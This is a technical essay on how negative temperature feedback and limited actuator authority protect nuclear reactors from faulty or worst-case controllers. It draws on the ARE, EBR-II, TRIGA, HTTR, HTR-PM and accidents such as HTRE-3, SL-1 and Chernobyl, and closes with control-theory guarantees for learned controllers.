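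Akcasu and Shotkin (1967), in *Power Oscillations and the Describing Function in Reactors with Linear Feedback*, studied reactors that oscillate permanently once their steady power exceeds a critical level. They derived formulas for the size and frequency of the oscillations, again neglecting delayed neutrons. A controller could start these oscillations just by raising the load enough to push the power past the critical level.

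Most of this work concerns an undisturbed reactor. A proof that swings die away when the rods are still doesn't bound the swings when a controller keeps moving the rods. To bound those swings, an engineer has to compare how fast the rods can add to H with how fast the damping removes it.

### Adding more than a dollar at once

Above a dollar of reactivity, the power can rise too fast for any heat to leave the core. The standard estimate of the resulting burst is named after the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Lothar Nordheim. In this estimate, only the excess reactivity ρ − β drives the burst, where ρ is the reactivity inserted in a sudden step and β is the delayed-neutron fraction, which equals one dollar.

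The power keeps rising until the fuel has warmed by (ρ − β)/|α|, which cancels the reactivity in excess of β. The power is then at its peak, so the fuel keeps warming as the power falls. The fall mirrors the rise and deposits the same amount of heat, so the total temperature rise is about 2(ρ − β)/|α|.

The estimate for peak power is C(ρ − β)²/(2|α|Λ). Doubling ρ − β doubles the temperature rise but quadruples the peak power. A shorter generation time Λ makes the peak higher and narrower without changing the temperature rise.

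If a step increase in the MSRE's reactivity exceeded a dollar by 0.2 percent δk/k, the fuel would warm by about 83°F, based on the figures above. The power would peak at around 720 megawatts, 90 times the reactor's normal full power, and the burst would end in about a second. The same excess in the ARE would have warmed the fuel by about 41°F.

The burst can still do damage even with such a modest temperature rise. The estimate assumes that reactivity falls as soon as the fuel warms, but in a molten-salt reactor, much of that fall happens because the salt expands and some of it leaves the core, which takes time. If the heat arrives faster than the salt can move, pressure builds up in the fuel tubes and the reactivity stays high for longer than estimated. The ARE did not test this because its rods moved too slowly.

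### A hostile controller on the rods

The ARE's designers kept the two main controls separate. Cottrell and colleagues describe a philosophy of using only absorber rods to control the nuclear process and only helium to control the power. A controller could therefore misuse either one without having the other. They also calculated how quickly different controls could change the reactivity:

| Control | Reactivity change per second |
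|---|---|
| Fuel blower, from rest to 1,500 rpm | 0.0035% |
| Regulating rod | 0.011% |
| Fuel pump, between rest and full flow | 0.013% |
| Three shim rods together, from 8 inches deep | 0.019% |

A hostile controller with access to all four rods but not the blower can overheat the reactor by up to the reserve of reactivity divided by |α|, and it can make the power jump or swing on the way. It has very little influence over the steady power.

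The rod drives limited this controller's speed because the designers chose motor speeds and gear ratios that let the shim rods add reactivity only slowly. This limit was inherent by the definition used here, because no part had to detect a fault and act. At high power, it gave the fuel time to respond. Even at the shim rods' fastest rate in the table, the fuel had to warm by only about 2°F per second to offset the added reactivity.

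The same rods were more dangerous at very low power. Starting from one watt, a controller withdrawing all three shim rods could have added nearly a dollar of reactivity in about 20 seconds. Because the fuel would hardly have warmed by then, the reactor period could have dropped to a second or less before the feedback had any effect. The feedback would still have ended the rise, but only after a burst of power.

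The ARE relied on engineered safeguards against this. During a low-power start, a period shorter than five seconds made the motors drive the shim rods back in, and a period of one second dropped them. Anyone could insert rods at any time, but interlock circuits blocked the withdrawal of shim rods unless certain conditions held. The operator could not override the fastest scram.

Engineered limits like these depend on correct measurements. The designers had included a circuit to drop the rods if fuel left the core at more than 1,550°F. During H-8, the fuel leaving the core reached 1,623°F according to the corrected readings, but the rods did not drop. The most likely reason is that the circuit relied on the thermocouples near the reactor, which read too low.

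### A hostile controller on the blower

Now suppose the hostile controller operates the blower while the rods stay still. It can set the steady power to anything up to the capacity of the cooling system, about 2.5 megawatts in the ARE. The negative coefficient does not prevent this, because it makes the reactor follow the load. At high power, the blower's effects were gentler than the rods' and took longer to appear, but the blower had far more influence over the steady power.

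The most immediate danger was that the fuel would freeze. The feedback keeps the core's mean temperature nearly constant, but the fuel returns from the heat exchanger colder as the load rises. In the 25-hour run it returned at 1,209°F. Drawing much more heat would have brought the coldest salt nearer to its freezing point, and frozen salt in a heat exchanger could have blocked the flow and cut off the reactor's main cooling.

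The designers therefore added an interlock that slowed the blower whenever fuel left the heat exchangers at less than 1,150°F, and kept it slow until the fuel had warmed up again. If the temperature fell below 1,100°F, another circuit dropped the rods. On November 12, while the crew were showing visitors how the reactor followed its load, the blower interlock tripped at 2.3 megawatts, and the power fell to 1.1 megawatts before the crew could raise it again.

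For the maximum-power run that day, the crew first raised the mean temperature to 1,340°F so they could cool the fuel harder without setting off the interlock. The rods did not set the power directly, but their position affected how much power the crew could safely draw.

Dropping the rods without stopping the blower would have made freezing more likely, because the blower would have kept removing heat that fission no longer replaced. Every scram in the ARE therefore also cut off the helium flow. A safety system that stopped the chain reaction but left a hostile controller in charge of the cooling could itself have caused the damage.

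A controller can also use the blower to make swings in power larger. In the simple model, changing the load adds to H when the controller cools harder while the fuel is already cold and eases off while it is hot. Even without aiming for runaway power, a controller can do damage by changing temperatures quickly. In one demonstration on November 12, the fuel entering the core cooled by 138°F in 53 seconds. If changes like this are repeated often enough, the pipes' expansion and contraction can crack the metal.

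A controller could also raise reactivity by sending cold liquid into the core, because a negative coefficient means that cooling adds reactivity. If it stopped the fuel pump, chilled the fuel outside the core and then restarted the pump, cold fuel would fill the core within seconds. Fuel 100°F colder than normal would add about 1 percent of reactivity, or nearly two and a half dollars. In the ARE, an interlock prevented this chilling by stopping the fuel blower when fuel flow was lost. A similar interlock stopped the sodium system's blowers when sodium flow was low, expressly to keep a slug of cold sodium out of the reactor.

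Even without chilling, stopping the pump keeps heat from reaching the exchangers and adds reactivity, because more delayed neutrons stay in the core. The crew did not vary the fuel flow at high power because they feared freezing the fuel in the pump.

### Low power and heat after shutdown

Extra cooling affects the reactor more violently at low power because the power has further to rise. Suppose the ARE is at one kilowatt and a controller turns up the blower to draw a megawatt of heat. The fuel cools, and its reactivity keeps rising until fission power has grown about a thousandfold. This explains the very short periods that Cottrell and colleagues extrapolated for one kilowatt.

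The fastest recorded cooling began at 280 kilowatts, when the temperature of the fuel entering the core fell by 2.75°F per second. If all the fuel in the core had cooled at that rate, the reactor would have gained a dollar of reactivity in about 15 seconds. The experimenters thought lower starting powers would have produced faster changes, but the crew were cautious at low power because they knew less about how the reactor would behave. An interlock also prevented the operator from raising the helium flow in normal operation unless the power was above ten kilowatts.

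After the chain reaction stops, fission products keep releasing heat as they decay, and the temperature coefficient cannot slow that decay. If the load removes less than this afterheat, the core keeps warming until other heat losses make up the difference. The limit u/|α| does not apply here because it assumes that fission supplies the heat.

Kerlin and colleagues attributed about 6 percent of the MSRE's power to delayed heat of this kind. The same share of the ARE's 2.5 megawatts would be about 150 kilowatts at first, falling over time. The ARE could probably have shed that much without active cooling, since its sodium system alone still lost about 200 kilowatts to its surroundings when the crew switched off the sodium blowers at high power. A larger reactor has more delayed heat per square foot of surface, so losses like these may not be enough to cool it.

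The ARE's interlocks stopped the blower after a scram, which would also have prevented the crew from cooling a core that was still producing heat. The designers therefore added a bypass switch, which the operator had to hold with one hand while restarting the blower with the other.

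## When has built-in feedback protected reactors, and when has it failed?

The ARE's crew kept their scram circuits in service throughout the experiment and never suddenly added a large amount of reactivity. Engineers at some later reactors deliberately shot rods out of the core, or stopped the coolant at full power with the emergency shutdown blocked, and relied on the reactor's own physics to keep the fuel intact. The fuel survived, but the designers of those reactors had chosen its material and the core's layout with such events in mind. In four accidents between 1955 and 1986, the feedback had the wrong sign, was too weak or came too late.

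### Removing the rods

In 1956 General Atomic set out to design a research reactor whose fuel would not melt even if someone suddenly removed all the control rods. A scram could not meet that requirement, because it works by inserting the control rods. The resulting reactor, TRIGA, first ran in 1958 and became one of the most widely used types of research reactor.

In most water-moderated reactors, the water that slows the neutrons (the moderator) warms only after heat has passed out of the fuel, which delays its feedback. TRIGA's designers needed a faster response, so they put much of the moderator inside the fuel by mixing the uranium with zirconium hydride, a metal compound that holds a lot of hydrogen. Fission heats this hydrogen at once. The hot hydrogen atoms vibrate harder and pass some of their energy to the slow neutrons that hit them, and these faster neutrons are more likely to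 leave the fuel without splitting any uranium. This lowers reactivity without any liquid having to expand or flow.

TRIGA's fuel coefficient is about −1 × 10⁻⁴ per °C, only a little more than half the strength of the ARE's fuel coefficient. Its advantage is that it acts almost instantly. If an ejected rod adds two dollars of reactivity, or 1.4 percent, in one step, the fuel warms by an average of 2 × 0.007/0.0001, or 140°C, by the Fuchs–Nordheim estimate. Operators of many TRIGAs deliberately shoot a rod out of the core with compressed air. The power passes 1,000 megawatts for about a hundredth of a second, and the burst ends before any rod goes back in.

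The protection still depends on how much reactivity the rods hold back. A four-dollar step would heat the fuel three times as much, by about 420°C on average and more at the hottest points. TRIGA's designers therefore had to limit the core's reserve of reactivity as well as choose the right fuel.

A Japanese experiment tested separately how far and how fast a control rod moves. The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), is a 30-megawatt reactor with a graphite core and helium coolant. In tests at 80 percent power, the crew switched off the automatic power control and withdrew the central pair of rods by 20, 30 or 40 millimetres, at 1 or 5 millimetres per second (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025, *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*).

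Each time, the power rose, peaked and settled without a scram. Withdrawing the rods faster gave a higher peak, because the heavy graphite core warmed too slowly to keep up with the power. The final power depended only on how far the rods were withdrawn. It was somewhat higher than before the withdrawal because the hotter core lost more heat, as in the ARE's experiment H-8. The crew had also cut the electricity to the drives of the other 15 pairs of rods, so no error could have added more reactivity than the central pair held.

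### Stopping the pumps at EBR-II

In a loss of cooling, no one adds reactivity, but the core keeps making heat that the coolant can't carry away. Argonne National Laboratory tested this on April 3, 1986, at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), an Idaho reactor that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core and main pumps sat in a large pool of liquid sodium.

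Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, report two tests that day. In the first, the crew blocked the scrams that normally respond to lost flow and switched off the main pumps with the reactor at or very near full power. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop, and a small battery-powered pump helped circulate the sodium. The core's temperature peaked after about 90 seconds, then fell as the fission power dropped towards zero. In the second test, the crew left the main pumps running but stopped the sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam plant. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, which shut down the chain reaction. The sodium leaving the core never got hotter than it had been at the start.

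The size of that 42°C follows from a simple balance. Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, write the change in reactivity between two steady states as:

δρ = A δP + B δ(P/F) + C δT

P is the power and F the coolant flow, both as fractions of their full values, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The ratio P/F measures how much the sodium warms as it passes through the core. A, B and C are all negative. If the rods stay still, δρ must come to zero.

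When the steam plant stops taking heat, the sodium flow stays at its full-power level and the power falls to zero. The fuel and the sodium in the core cool relative to the incoming sodium, which restores the roughly 30 cents (0.30 of a dollar) of reactivity lost at full power. The incoming sodium must warm enough to cancel this gain. Each °C of warming removes about 0.72 cents, so the sodium must warm by 30/0.72, or about 42°C.

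When the main pumps stop, T stays roughly constant. Setting δρ to zero then gives P/F = (A + B)/(AF + B), which approaches 1 + A/B as the flow becomes very small. Planchon and colleagues put at least 85 percent of EBR-II's power feedback in the B term, so P/F can end up at most about 18 percent above normal. The sodium normally warmed by 102°C in the core, so after the pumps stop it should eventually leave no more than about 18°C hotter than usual.

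This result depends on the fuel being metal. Metal conducts heat well, so EBR-II's fuel ran only a little hotter than the sodium around it, and cooling the fuel added little reactivity. Uranium oxide conducts poorly and runs much hotter inside, which makes A larger. In a reactor with A twice as large as B, the sodium would have to warm by three times the normal amount before the feedback balanced. A strong fuel coefficient helps when someone pulls out a rod, but it makes the temperature rise harder to limit when the pumps stop, because the fuel cools and adds reactivity as the power falls.

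The balance says nothing about the peak before the reactor settles. If the flow drops faster than the power, the sodium and fuel overheat for a while. Planchon and colleagues calculated these peaks for the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, in the hottest fuel assembly, with an allowance for uncertainty:

| Time for the main pumps to stop, from full power | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
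|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 604°C |
| 300 seconds | 672°C |
| 95 seconds | 802°C |

In the 95-second test, energy stored in the spinning motor-generator sets kept the pumps turning. In the slower tests, an electronic controller reduced the pump speed to imitate heavier pumps. The battery-powered pump ran only in the 95-second test, so the test figures probably understate the benefit of slowing the pumps gradually.

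The 802°C was above the usual limit of 715°C for an expected fault. Before the test, the engineers heated fuel samples in a furnace and ran one assembly in the reactor at high temperature until its cladding split and released gas. The results persuaded them that the fuel could withstand the higher temperature for the short time involved. They also approached the test gradually, through 18 earlier loss-of-flow tests that began at a sixth of full power.

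How the engineers handled the control rods matters more to the question of bad controllers than any of these temperatures. They calculated that a rod driven out during a loss-of-flow test could "easily overpower the reactivity feedbacks". The usual scram for excessive power would not have helped, because the runaway would have started from low power and low flow. They therefore cut the electricity to the rod-drive motors, left the rods free to drop, and added a scram that would act if the sodium in the core got too hot. EBR-II thus survived the loss of its pumps with no controller able to drive its rods, which does not show that it would survive a controller that could misuse both the pumps and the rods.

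Chang and colleagues wanted to turn that precaution into a way of running the plant. They planned tests that would switch off the rod drives and vary the power between 40 and 100 percent using only the two sodium flows and the turbine valve. If routine operation did not need the rods, designers could give them less reactivity, and a runaway rod would do less harm.

In the worst controller failure they found in this scheme, the controller drove the flow in the steam plant's sodium loop to its maximum while the reactor was at low power. Colder sodium would then raise the power while the flow through the core was still low, and the core could overheat if the trip on its outlet temperature also failed. They thought this combination very unlikely, and slow enough for an operator to step in, but the ARE's blower made the same kind of attack possible.

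### Two gas-cooled reactors

JAEA reports that it later ran a similar test on the HTTR, on March 27 and 28, 2024, without inserting any rods. The crew stopped all three helium circulators while the reactor was at its full power of 30 megawatts. The core warmed, and within 15 minutes the power had fallen almost to zero.

JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) describes how the core slowly lost heat through the vessel wall while the xenon in the fuel decayed. Both changes added reactivity, and the chain reaction started again about 14 hours into the test. The power then settled at about 1.2 percent of full power, or 360 kilowatts. JAEA calculated that the fuel was at about 800°C by then, below its design limit of 1,600°C.

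This is the ARE's load-following, but much slower, with the vessel wall as the load. As in the ARE, the feedback could hold the reactor in a safe state but could not permanently stop the chain reaction.

During the HTTR's full-power test, water-cooled panels around the vessel also helped by carrying the heat away. *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, lists a companion test without the panels, but at only 9 megawatts. None of the programme's three tests combined full power with the panels off.

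China's HTR-PM is much larger, with two reactors designed to produce 250 megawatts each and hundreds of thousands of graphite-coated fuel balls in each core. In 2023 its engineers cut off the electricity to each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts. The helium blowers and the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and both reactors cooled without emergency cooling.

Accounts differ on the date of the first test. World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* gives August 13, while Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, gives August 23. Both give September 1 for the second test. Dong co-wrote the July 2024 *Joule* paper on the tests.

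Neither HTR-PM test relied on the temperature coefficient alone. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, explains that the loss of cooling triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods. GRS describes the purpose as showing that afterheat could escape without pumps. The tests are therefore good evidence about heat removal on a commercial scale, but weak evidence that feedback could have replaced the rods. The HTTR's smaller test is more useful for judging that.

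The afterheat could escape because the HTR-PM has a low power density. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts it at about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that in a commercial pressurised-water reactor. Heat can pass through the graphite to the vessel wall by conduction and radiation, and from there to a cooling system outside, before the fuel reaches its limit of about 1,620°C. The low density also raises the cost of the plant's electricity, which its researchers put at about 20 percent above that of commercial pressurised-water plants.

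A reactor may be inherently safe against one accident and not another. A Tsinghua University spokesperson called the HTR-PM "the so-called inherently safe reactor", but GRS objects to applying the term to a whole plant and cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency against doing so. In the HTR-PM, the steam generators run at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push water into the core and raise its reactivity. The 2023 tests did not include such a leak. The steam generators sit lower than the reactor and can be isolated and depressurized, which reduces the risk.

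### An automatic controller that melted its fuel

The clearest case of a controller defeating a reactor's built-in feedback comes from the same aircraft programme as the ARE. General Electric was developing a rival design, in which air passed directly through the reactor to jet engines. Its third test reactor was the Heat Transfer Reactor Experiment No. 3 (HTRE-3), in Idaho. On the evening of November 18, 1958, the crew set an automatic servo to bring HTRE-3 to 0.12 megawatts, the reactor's highest power so far. The same set-up had worked at half that power a few hours earlier.

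General Electric's *Summary Report of HTRE No. 3 Nuclear Excursion* traces the excursion to a filter left in the wiring of the neutron detectors. These detectors, called ion chambers, pass a current that should grow in proportion to the reactor's power. The filter contained a one-megohm resistor and the supply was set to 800 volts, so by Ohm's law the current could not exceed 0.8 milliamperes, however high the power went.

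The servo's target was a reading of 0.64 milliamperes. At that current, the resistor alone would have used 640 of the 800 volts, leaving too little for the chamber to work properly. The reading stopped short of the target, and the servo withdrew more rods to raise it. The high-power scram needed 0.96 milliamperes, which the circuit could not deliver. A second detector channel backed up the scram, but it had the same filter.

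The error grew as gamma radiation built up in the chambers and part of the current leaked to earth, so the indicated power fell while the real power was still climbing. The circuits that measured the reactor period had also reached their maximum and showed a steady signal. Both the servo's input and the instrument readings therefore suggested that the reactor needed more reactivity.

The last warning came from the thermocouples, too late to prevent the middle stages of the fuel elements from melting, at about 2,500°F. The thermocouples were in the last of each element's 19 stages. General Electric thought the melting had probably damaged their wires and made them read high, which set off the scram. The operator pressed the manual scram about three seconds later.

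The reactor had released about 770 megawatt-seconds of heat, which would have taken an hour and three-quarters at the intended power. General Electric estimated the peak at between 100 and 500 megawatts, roughly 800 to 4,000 times the intended power. Fuel melted in the middle of every element. The blowers could remove very little of the heat because they were supplying only about 2 percent of the airflow that the engines would have provided at full power.

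HTRE-3 had a positive moderator coefficient, as the ARE did, but General Electric found no sign that it contributed to the excursion. The moderator did not reach its highest temperature until minutes after the scram. The rods were not especially fast either, since the reactor period stayed longer than five seconds for most of the power rise. Before the fuel melted, the reactor's feedback was too weak to cancel the reactivity that the rods were adding.

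A strong negative effect did appear once the fuel melted. The rings of fuel around the middle of the core collapsed, which removed about 2.1 percent of reactivity. General Electric called this "a fail-safe mechanism inherent in the reactor" and compared it to a fuse. The description is fair, but an inherent limit can still act too late to prevent damage. This one didn't save the fuel, though it probably protected the moderator and the shield.

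The servo worked as its designers intended. The filter was carried over out of habit from the two earlier HTRE reactors, whose detectors drew less current, and it was not in the drawings for the third. The voltage was wrong because the settings for two types of detector had been swapped on a checklist. Either mistake alone might have been harmless. At the recommended 1,500 volts, the reading might have reached its target even with the filter, and the servo might have stopped.

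### When heat adds reactivity

Three years earlier, on November 29, 1955, about half the core of the Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) had melted during a test. Its operators knew that the reactor became unstable when they reduced the coolant flow, and they were raising the power with the flow stopped to study why. When the power began to climb too fast, an operator first used the slow rod drive instead of the fast shutdown, and the delay of a few seconds was long enough for the core to melt.

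EBR-I's feedback was negative once all its parts had warmed up, but its first response was positive. Each thin fuel rod got hotter on the side facing the centre of the core. That side expanded more, so the rod bowed inwards, which brought the uranium closer together and added reactivity. The structure holding the rods expanded more slowly, and its expansion removed reactivity. In the ARE, the negative effect came first and the positive one followed.

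Argonne later fitted EBR-I with a core whose rods could not bow freely, and the instability disappeared. In the calculations for EBR-II, Chang and colleagues still allowed for 2.5 cents of positive reactivity from bowing, compared with a total effect of −27.5 cents between zero and full power.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a larger positive effect. The accident happened on April 26, 1986, three weeks after the EBR-II tests, according to the Department of Energy. In this design, graphite slowed the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When more of the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so reactivity rose. The fuel's own temperature coefficient was negative and could outweigh the effect of the steam at normal power, but not at low power, where any rise in power caused a further rise.

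During a test of the plant's electrical supply, the crew had the reactor at about 200 megawatts, a sixteenth of its full thermal power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. As the pumps slowed, more of the water boiled. The crew then pressed the emergency shutdown button to insert the rods. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. As the rods started down from the top of the core, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channels and added reactivity there. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the power surged within the first few.

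Chernobyl's operators and its shutdown system both contributed to the accident, and the reactor's physics left no margin for error in either. Before the accident, losing all the water from a core of this type could add about 4.5 dollars of reactivity. Soviet engineers later changed the fuel in the surviving reactors and added fixed absorbers, which reduced the figure to about 0.7 dollars. Losing the water still added reactivity, but boiling alone could no longer push the reactor past one dollar. The engineers also changed the control rods so that inserting them no longer added reactivity.

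### When the feedback comes too late

The SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, had negative feedback. If its water boiled, the steam slowed fewer neutrons than liquid water would, and the chain reaction weakened. On January 3, 1961, three men were reassembling the reactor's rod drives during a shutdown, and one of them lifted the central rod by hand much farther than the job required. Reactivity passed one dollar, the point at which prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. Power doubled every few thousandths of a second until it peaked at around 20,000 megawatts, and all three men died.

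The feedback did end the burst, as steam formed and the core came apart. The total energy was only about 130 megawatt-seconds, less than a minute of the reactor's normal output of 3 megawatts. HTRE-3 released nearly six times as much and damaged little beyond its fuel. SL-1 was more destructive because it released its energy faster. Its fuel plates heated so quickly that water flashed into steam and drove the water above it against the lid of the vessel. Pressures reached about 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the whole vessel jumped about nine feet.

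Researchers at a neighbouring test reactor, SPERT I, ejected rods from a core with similar plate-type fuel to find the limits of this kind of protection. As they shortened the reactor period from one test to the next, the bursts were harmless at first, but below a certain period they began to damage the fuel plates. TRIGA can withstand much shorter periods because its main feedback acts before heat leaves the fuel.

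SL-1 also let too much reactivity be added too quickly. The central rod alone was worth enough to take the reactor past a dollar of reactivity, and a person could lift it by hand in a fraction of a second. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* examines that rod's worth and the practice of moving rods by hand during assembly. In the ARE, even the motors could not have added reactivity that fast.

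### The conditions for inherent protection

These tests and accidents suggest four conditions for built-in feedback to protect a reactor. The first three concern the chain reaction, and the fourth concerns the heat that remains after it stops.

| Condition | What has to be true of the plant | Where it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sign | Rising power lowers reactivity in every state the plant can reach, from the first instant onwards | EBR-I, Chernobyl |
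| Speed | Reactivity falls before the heat damages the fuel or the vessel | SL-1 |
| Strength | The feedback can cancel all the reactivity that anything can add, at a temperature the fuel can survive | HTRE-3 |
| Heat path | Leftover heat can escape without pumps or outside power | Fukushima Daiichi |

The feedback has to be negative in every state the plant can reach, including those its owners don't intend to use. Chernobyl's designers did not mean it to run for long at 200 megawatts with nearly all the rods out, but nothing in the plant kept the crew from taking it there. EBR-I shows that the feedback also has to be negative before temperatures settle. A measurement of that reactor's settled temperature coefficient would have given a negative number.

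The strength of the feedback depends on the size of the coefficient relative to the reactivity available from rods and other sources. Designers can increase the coefficient or reduce the available reactivity, and the second is often better. With a larger coefficient, cold coolant adds more reactivity, and strong feedback from the fuel's temperature makes a reactor settle at a higher temperature after its pumps fail. Putting less reactivity in the rods avoids both problems, but the plant then needs another way to change its power and make up for fuel that burns away.

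A reactor can meet the first three conditions and still melt. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, control rods stopped the chain reactions in the three operating reactors after the earthquake. The tsunami then cut off the electricity that the cooling systems needed, and heat from decaying fission products melted all three cores over the following days.

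## Can a plant's stability bound any learned controller attached to it?

A plant's stability can bound the effect of any learned controller if the plant is stable without a controller and its actuators have limited authority. The plant then stays within a fixed distance of its resting state whatever commands it receives, even from a partly trained neural network. Some plants don't meet those conditions, and for others the distance is too large to be useful. Control theory has other guarantees for such cases, but they place requirements on the controller, the engineer's model or an added safety system.

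### Two plants that differ in one number

Take a plant with a single quantity x that ought to be zero, such as a temperature measured from its normal value. At each step the controller sends a command u, and the actuator cannot deliver more than 0.1 in either direction. Now compare two such plants, where x′ is the value of x one step later:

x′ = 0.8x + u

x′ = 1.2x + u

If u is zero, the first plant loses a fifth of its deviation at every step and the second gains a fifth.

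In the first plant, the deviation one step later is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1. If |x| is 0.5, this bound is 0.5 again, and if |x| is larger, the deviation shrinks. A plant that starts within 0.5 of zero therefore stays in that range, and one that starts outside closes in on it. From a starting value of 10, x is below 0.61 after 20 steps and below 0.52 after 30, even if the controller always pushes outwards as hard as it can. This holds however the controller chooses u, so the controller could be a large neural network, a random number generator or a saboteur who knows the plant perfectly.

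The limit of 0.5 is the largest command, 0.1, divided by the fraction of its deviation that the plant loses at each step, 0.2. The ARE's temperature limit, u/|α|, has the same form. A plant that lost only 1 percent of its deviation per step would also be stable, but its limit would be 10.

In the second plant, by contrast, no controller can bring x back once |x| exceeds 0.5, because the plant adds more to the deviation at each step than the actuator can remove. If x has reached 0.6, for example, the best possible command, −0.1, gives 0.62, and the best command after that gives 0.644. Within 0.5, a good controller can return the plant to zero. But a bad controller that starts at zero and pushes four times in the same direction drives x to 0.54, and even a perfect replacement could not then return the plant to zero.

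In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) warned that a controller with bounded authority can stabilise any unstable plant from only some starting states. The printed version (Stein, 2003) illustrates this with the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, without automatic control, a small error in the angle of its nose would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. In simulations, the aircraft responded normally to small commands. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

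A prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable, crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein cites press reports that its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. An actuator's speed, like its strength, can therefore limit its authority.

### When a steady push is not the worst case

Dividing the largest command by the strength of the plant's correction gives too low a limit if the plant tends to swing. In the plant x′ = −0.8x + u, x changes sign at every step as it settles when u is zero. If the controller holds u at 0.1, x settles at about 0.056. If it switches u between +0.1 and −0.1 in time with the plant, x swings between +0.5 and −0.5, nine times as far from zero. Moving control rods in time with a reactor's swings is the same kind of attack.

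For a linear plant, engineers can calculate the true limit by following the effect of a single push. In both stable examples, a push of size 1 leaves deviations of size 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. These add up to 5, and multiplying by the authority of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.5. The sum is much larger for a plant with little damping, because the effect of each push lasts a long time.

A nonlinear plant's deviation may have no limit, even if the plant settles whenever the controller is off. For example, if dx/dt = −x + ux, any deviation dies away when u is zero but grows without bound when u is held at 2. The command u multiplies the state x instead of adding to it, as reactivity multiplies the power of a reactor. The plant still settles if the actuator cannot push u as high as 1, so whether it is safe to connect to an arbitrary controller depends on both the plant and the actuator.

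The property that engineers need here is input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A plant has it if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u|)

The first term covers the starting state and fades to zero with time. The second depends only on the largest command and is zero if there are no commands. For the plant x′ = 0.8x + u, the two terms are 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| and 5 times the largest |u|. In lecture notes hosted by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), Sontag stresses that the definition accounts for both initial states and transients, so it also covers the time before the plant settles. The definition does not require γ to be small, so an engineer still has to calculate γ for the actual actuators and compare it with what the plant can survive.

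Limiting a controller's authority also limits the good it can do. Suppose outside disturbances can push the first plant by up to 0.05 per step. With no controller, they can drive it as far as 0.25 from zero. A controller needs an authority of at least 0.05 to cancel the worst of them, but a bad controller with that authority could push in the same direction as the disturbance and double the deviation to 0.5.

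### Passive plants and the power grid

Some plants stay stable even with a strong controller, as long as the controller always pushes against the deviation. Passive plants, such as the reactor in the simple model, are the main example. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees*, use a strict form of passivity that holds around any resting state:

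dS/dt ≤ −ρ|y − y*|² + (y − y*)(u − u*)

S is the stored energy, measured from the resting state like the reactor's H. The plant's output is y, and ρ is a positive number that describes its damping. The stars mark resting values. Only the last term can increase S. If the controller lowers u whenever y is too high and raises it whenever y is too low, that term is never positive, so S keeps falling. The argument holds however strongly the controller responds.

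Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, applied a closely related idea to electricity grids. A grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Batteries and solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can adjust their power very quickly. Engineers usually program inverters with droop control, which makes the adjustment proportional to the frequency error. Cui and colleagues trained neural networks to find better curves relating the adjustment to the error.

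A single generator is enough to show why the shape of the curve matters. Let ω be the frequency error and u(ω) the power that the controller removes in response. M stands for the generator's inertia, D for its natural damping and p for the net power fed in, so that

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω)

Let ω* be the frequency error at which everything balances, and take V = ½M(ω − ω*)² as a measure of how far the generator is from it. Then

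dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

If u always rises with ω, a property called monotonicity, the two brackets in the last term have the same sign and their product cannot be negative. V then falls until the generator reaches ω*. The proof for a whole grid also uses monotonicity, but adds terms for the energy stored between generators.

Cui and colleagues built this property into the network. Its output is a curve made of straight segments, and training adjusts their slopes. The formula for the slopes allows only zero or positive values, so the curve never turns downwards. The curve also passes through zero, and the output is capped at what each inverter can deliver. The proof therefore covers the controller no matter when training stops or how badly it goes.

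The researchers tested the controllers in a simulation of the New England grid with 39 connection points and 10 generators. The training loss combined the largest frequency error with the control effort, and the trained controllers reduced it by about 11 percent compared with the best linear droop control. A network without the monotone structure made the frequency oscillate wildly on the simulated grid, even though its loss had fallen and levelled off during training. The researchers explain that training can check only a finite number of runs, and each training run covered just two simulated seconds.

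The proof assumes lines that lose no power, steady voltages and phase angles that differ by less than 90° between connected points. Cui and colleagues treat every state that meets this angle condition as a safe starting point, which seems too broad. A generator running much faster than its neighbours could push the angle difference past 90° before it slowed down, so the starting frequencies need a limit too.

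The 2023 paper extends the method to controllers with many inputs and outputs, and adds a term that removes any lasting error. In simulations of traffic and power networks, the structured controllers reduced the penalty assigned to settling by at least 30 percent compared with the best linear controllers. In one test, 20 vehicles had to adjust to a common speed. With an unstructured network trained on six-second runs, the speeds seemed stable for about ten seconds and then diverged rapidly. The proof for the structured controllers does not account for noise and applies only to passive plants.

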